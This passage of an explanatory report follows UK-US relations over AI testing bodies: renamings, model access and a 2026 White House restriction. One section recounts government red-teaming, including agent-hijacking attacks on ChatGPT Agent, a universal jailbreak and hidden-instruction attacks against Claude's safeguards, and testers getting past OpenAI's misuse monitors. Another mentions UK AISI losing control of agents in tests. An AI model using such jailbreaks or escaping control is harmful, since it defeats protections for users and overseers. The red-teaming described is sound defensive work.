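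In May 2024, long before the institute's name changed, MPs on the science committee expressed "major concern" that it could not get access to developers' future models, according to Research Professional News. Labour promised binding rules in its manifesto that summer. In early 2025, a few weeks before Kyle's speech in Munich, a minister told a peer in the *FST letter on AI governance* that the government was committed to establishing the institute "as a statutory body".

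The government has done neither. In May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach, in an exchange published by Westminster Brief. She said the institute's testing had not prevented Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing more than three million sexualised images. The minister replied that many of those images were already illegal and that there were "ongoing conversations on further policy". In October Narayan said the government would "legislate wherever necessary", which does not commit it to a law unless it decides one is necessary. Most recently, Burnham has promised to push internationally for major safeguards before he hosts the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026).

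A British law would be only a partial help because, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted, most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, and a company that wanted British customers would probably comply. It would be much harder to obtain a model that a company was still using only internally in the United States. If the US government told American companies not to share a model, they could not obey both governments. In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to hold models back from the institute, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the institute took 17 days to regain access.

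### The June 2026 order and the Anthropic case

The American center can't compel access either, but the US government has found ways to pressure developers. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6. In October, Lawfare, a publication on national security law, described the result as a de facto licensing system.

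That seems a fair description of the effect, because it is hard to refuse a request for early access from a government that has just taken a competitor's best products off the market for nearly three weeks. But a real licensing law would set out what a company must show to get approval, how long officials have to decide and how to appeal. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information, a technology news site.

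The power also belongs to the Commerce Department, not the center, since a different Commerce bureau administers export controls. The center could supply the evidence for such a decision, which would make its tests matter far more than its budget suggests and make publishing its findings more important. The White House had removed the center's director over ties to Anthropic two months before the department acted against the company, so outsiders had reason to want proof that the decision was based on tests and not on the quarrel with Anthropic.

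### Do money, leadership and law explain the difference in output?

The British institute produces more work than the American center in large part because it has more money. With $10 million a year, the American center could not fund the British institute's persuasion study and custom-built hacking ranges alongside its other work. The Alignment Project's £27 million, some of it from outside partners, is more than three times the American center's annual budget.

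The center publishes results on Chinese models but keeps its results on American ones private. Money does not explain the difference, because the center has already paid for the American tests and writing a summary costs little by comparison.

The turnover of directors doesn't explain the focus on Chinese models either, because that series of reports began in September 2025, seven months before the White House removed Burns. The turnover might explain the gap in August. The law explains the focus even less, because US AISI and the British institute both published results on American models without any legal power over the developers.

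What each government asked for better explains the difference between the two bodies. The center has published what the Trump administration directed it to publish in its AI Action Plan, while British ministers have given the institute multi-year funding and let it publish uncomfortable results. It is hard to infer these choices from either body's name.

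## Do the two bodies still work together?

UK AISI and the American center still share methods and sometimes test the same models, but Britain now depends heavily on American goodwill. The only joint model assessment the two bodies published after the renamings was of a Chinese model. Two months later, the White House asked American companies not to give British testers new models until US agencies had reviewed them.

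### Security testing in 2025

Both bodies continued their testing after the renaming. In the summer of 2025 they were looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and the companies published accounts of the results on 12 September.

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI, as the American center was then called, found two new flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer and uses websites on a person's behalf. Together, the flaws could have let a skilled attacker control the systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. The center's staff first thought other protections would stop attackers from using the flaws. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

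UK AISI worked on a different danger, biological misuse. In May 2025 it began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against such misuse, and it continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave UK AISI much of the access the institute had argued for in 2024, including "helpful only" models, prototypes of the safeguards, and the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor users' conversations. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI would find a way past the safeguards, OpenAI would strengthen them, and UK AISI would try again.

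They sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some of the faults they reported let harmful material into or out of the product without triggering moderation. OpenAI changed the product's configuration to stop this and retrained some of its filters. By the end, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak. OpenAI had switched off bans for the testers, but their attempts raised so many flags that it would probably have banned ordinary users before they found one.

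According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave both bodies access to its systems at various stages of development. The two bodies found hidden-instruction attacks that got past Claude's protections, and a universal jailbreak that ordinary detection tools missed. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that Anthropic considered this jailbreak so serious that it restructured its whole safeguard system instead of patching the flaw.

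The companies wrote these accounts, chose what to disclose and had an interest in looking cooperative. But they admitted to some embarrassing faults, and both governments endorsed the accounts. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* said the work showed the value of a "UK-US partnership on AI security". NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) said the center had completed its evaluations in partnership with the British institute.

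It is harder to tell how close that partnership was. In the 2024 tests, both institutes examined the same model and published a shared report. By OpenAI's account, in 2025 they worked in separate teams and mostly looked for different dangers. This was a sensible way for two small bodies to divide a large job, but it gave the public no common set of results, and the companies decided how much to disclose.

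The two governments' language had converged. NIST wrote that both bodies were working towards "promoting secure AI innovation". The technology memorandum that the two governments signed that month, during Trump's state visit to Britain, used almost the same phrase. It also committed them to "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks", according to Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption*.

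### Kimi K3

The next joint report, on Kimi K3, came out on 23 July 2026, 19 months after the report on o1. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI had released the model a week earlier and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, so the report gave defenders a few days' notice of what anyone would soon be able to download.

The testers gave K3 two hacking tests. The first, ExploitBench, is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It measures how far a model gets from a flaw towards a working attack. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, meaning the attacker can run any program on the target. The second test was UK AISI's 32-step takeover of a weakly defended company network, which Claude Mythos Preview was the first to complete, in April.

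| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (Chinese, open-weight) | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | – |
| ExploitBench tasks reaching arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

NIST said K3 performed "significantly below" the most recent leading models at hacking. That is accurate, but K3 still completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, and a real attacker can try more than once. Its safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack.

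K3 was not far behind in time either. In UK AISI's April results, the second-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps of the same attack on average. K3, a Chinese model, was at about that level three months later. A separate UK AISI estimate, published in July, found that the hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched that of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

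The assessment was preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests the two bodies could run. They estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, which makes the estimate less certain than those for other models.

NIST did not explain why the two bodies chose this model, but it suited both. Trump's AI Action Plan had told the center to evaluate Chinese models, and Kyle had told the British institute to examine models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Both governments listed hacking as a serious risk. The findings contained no American company's secrets, and publishing them could not embarrass a developer whose cooperation either body needed. The center had published no joint report on a named American model since 2024, so a new one would have been more awkward.

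The assessment shows that the two staffs could still work together quickly, but it is weaker evidence that their governments would agree on a harder case.

### A network without "safety"

The two bodies also meet in a larger group, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. By February 2026 its members had renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

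Its main published work is on how to test AI. In February, before a summit in India, it set out points of agreement and open questions on evaluation. In July its members met in Seoul and followed this with a description of best practice. Britain seems to play a leading role. In April the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said Britain would publish best practice on evaluating models at the July meeting, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

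The new name must reflect coordination in one sense, because a shared body can hardly change its name without its members' consent. That makes it better evidence of coordination than the two national renamings. But the members chose a description of technical work rather than Britain's "security" or America's "innovation". That work is close to NIST's traditional business, and a government could accept the description whatever it thought of the word "safety". The Trump administration disliked that word, so a neutral name probably made it easier for the center to remain a member, although no member is known to have said so.

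Some members kept using the word "safety" at home. In May 2026, UK AISI announced a closer partnership with the Australian AI Safety Institute. In June, Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on "advanced AI safety and security". Britain's continued use of the word suggests that the members had no common policy of dropping it.

### Middle powers

Kendall made her remark about best practice on 28 April 2026, when she told reporters that Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers", such as France, Germany and Canada. The aim was to help shape a technology that the United States and China dominate. She said that UK AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview earlier that month had made many countries keen to learn from the institute. The agreements with Australia and Germany followed within about two months.

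The dates don't fit well with the idea that this was a response to American pressure. Kendall spoke more than six weeks before the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, and almost five months before the White House's request about British testing. She also said the plan should not be seen as weakening Britain's "deep, close and enduring relationship" with the United States. ARY News, which carried a Reuters report, noted that five American companies control about 70% of the world's computing power for AI.

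The UK's agreement with Australia covers evaluation practices and the sharing of research findings, which can improve everyone's tests. But Australia can't give UK AISI an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic. Middle powers might have a better chance of getting access to such models if they bargained as a group, since together they are a large market. They would first have to agree on what to ask for and what to do if a company or the White House refused.

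In June, after the Commerce Department blocked foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Downing Street spent several days asking for an exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* quoted a Telegraph source as saying there was "zero chance" of special treatment. American officials indicated that any relief would more likely apply to every country. In July the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign policy think tank, wrote that it was unclear whether Britain would have access to the most advanced AI, and on what terms.

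### September 2026

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a restricted set of approved partners on 1 September. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that the company had not given the model to UK AISI before launch, although comparable American organisations had received it. No developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to the newspaper's report as cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming protectionist and falling into line with the Trump administration. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described a related fear that only Washington would review frontier models in future.

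Anthropic did not explain its decision not to submit Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute. It had said in its launch announcement that only American organisations could use the model for now, and that it was working with the US government to admit others "as quickly as possible", according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*.

The British government avoided a quarrel. According to AJ Bell, when the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked about the report in the Commons, Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help to keep people safer. The Cabinet Office said that UK AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. At that point, it was reasonable to think Mythos 5.1 might be a single exception.

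Continued cooperation looked less likely after 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. Politico cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Neither company would comment, and the White House did not reply to either outlet (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026).

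The administration official said the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models. The official gave a second reason, that "they're American companies", and said the policy had been the same for every new frontier model.

The first reason makes some sense. A model that is good at finding software flaws can find them in American power stations and banks, and a government would like to fix those flaws before more people have the model. But giving it to a few allied testers adds little danger unless it leaks or they lose control of it. UK AISI had lost control of agents in its own tests in July. That would have been a better argument, but the reported justification did not mention it. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's former chief scientist, said in October that the developers' own security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

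The claim about policy is partly right. The voluntary framework in Trump's June order already put the US government ahead of any other "trusted partner", and a classified threshold determined which models it covered. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes the order as part of a broader move to treat frontier AI as a national security matter. So the September request had a published basis. But UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release earlier that month. Either US agencies had finished testing Astra by then or the administration had not applied its policy to every model.

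The request came at an awkward moment for Burnham, who had met Trump at the United Nations on 22 September. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that on the same day Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

### How long did the restriction last?

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. According to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), the newspaper credited the reversal to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, and said the change covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Reuters got no immediate reply from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic.

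The often-repeated figure of 17 days is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Nobody has published the date of the request or the reversal, so the restriction could have been longer or shorter. It was certainly longer for Mythos 5.1, because 40 days passed between that model's launch and the news of the reversal.

Some later evidence suggests that access returned in practice. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November, with the safeguards switched off, and it could hardly have done so without OpenAI's help. The results don't show whether Anthropic has resumed sharing its models before release.

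### Did the language of security help?

The new name Kyle gave the British institute did not protect its access. The White House still put British testers behind American ones, even though by September 2026 both governments had been describing their work as security for more than a year and had a signed memorandum and a recent joint report.

"Security" may even have been the wrong word for this purpose. A government that sees AI safety as a shared scientific problem has a reason to let other countries' experts examine its companies' models, while one that sees the models as national security assets has a reason to examine them first and alone. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argued similarly after the Financial Times report that Washington increasingly saw its lead in AI as a security asset and might regard a British-led network of testers as an attempt to govern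 American technology from abroad. He called any British strategy that relied on the institute for more than two years "unserious". The reversal in October counts against such a firm forecast, though two years have not yet passed.

In Kyle's announcement, his department also promised that the institute would not work on freedom of speech, but that concession seems to have won little goodwill either. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, responded to the Mythos 5.1 report by suggesting that Britain might get earlier access to American software if it were not "the global leader in censorship". He was complaining about British rules for online speech, which the institute had nothing to do with.

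Relations might have been worse if Britain had kept the old name. The White House did give way, and Narayan may have found it easier to lobby for a security institute than for a safety institute. This can't be tested, but Anthropic and OpenAI both shared models with the British institute in 2024, when both countries' institutes still had "safety" in their names, and no American official is known to have objected at the time.

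Britain's better argument for access is probably that its tests are useful to the United States. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that UK AISI had more capacity overall than its American counterpart. In July, when the center tested how well Kimi K3 could attack a company, it used a network that the British had built.
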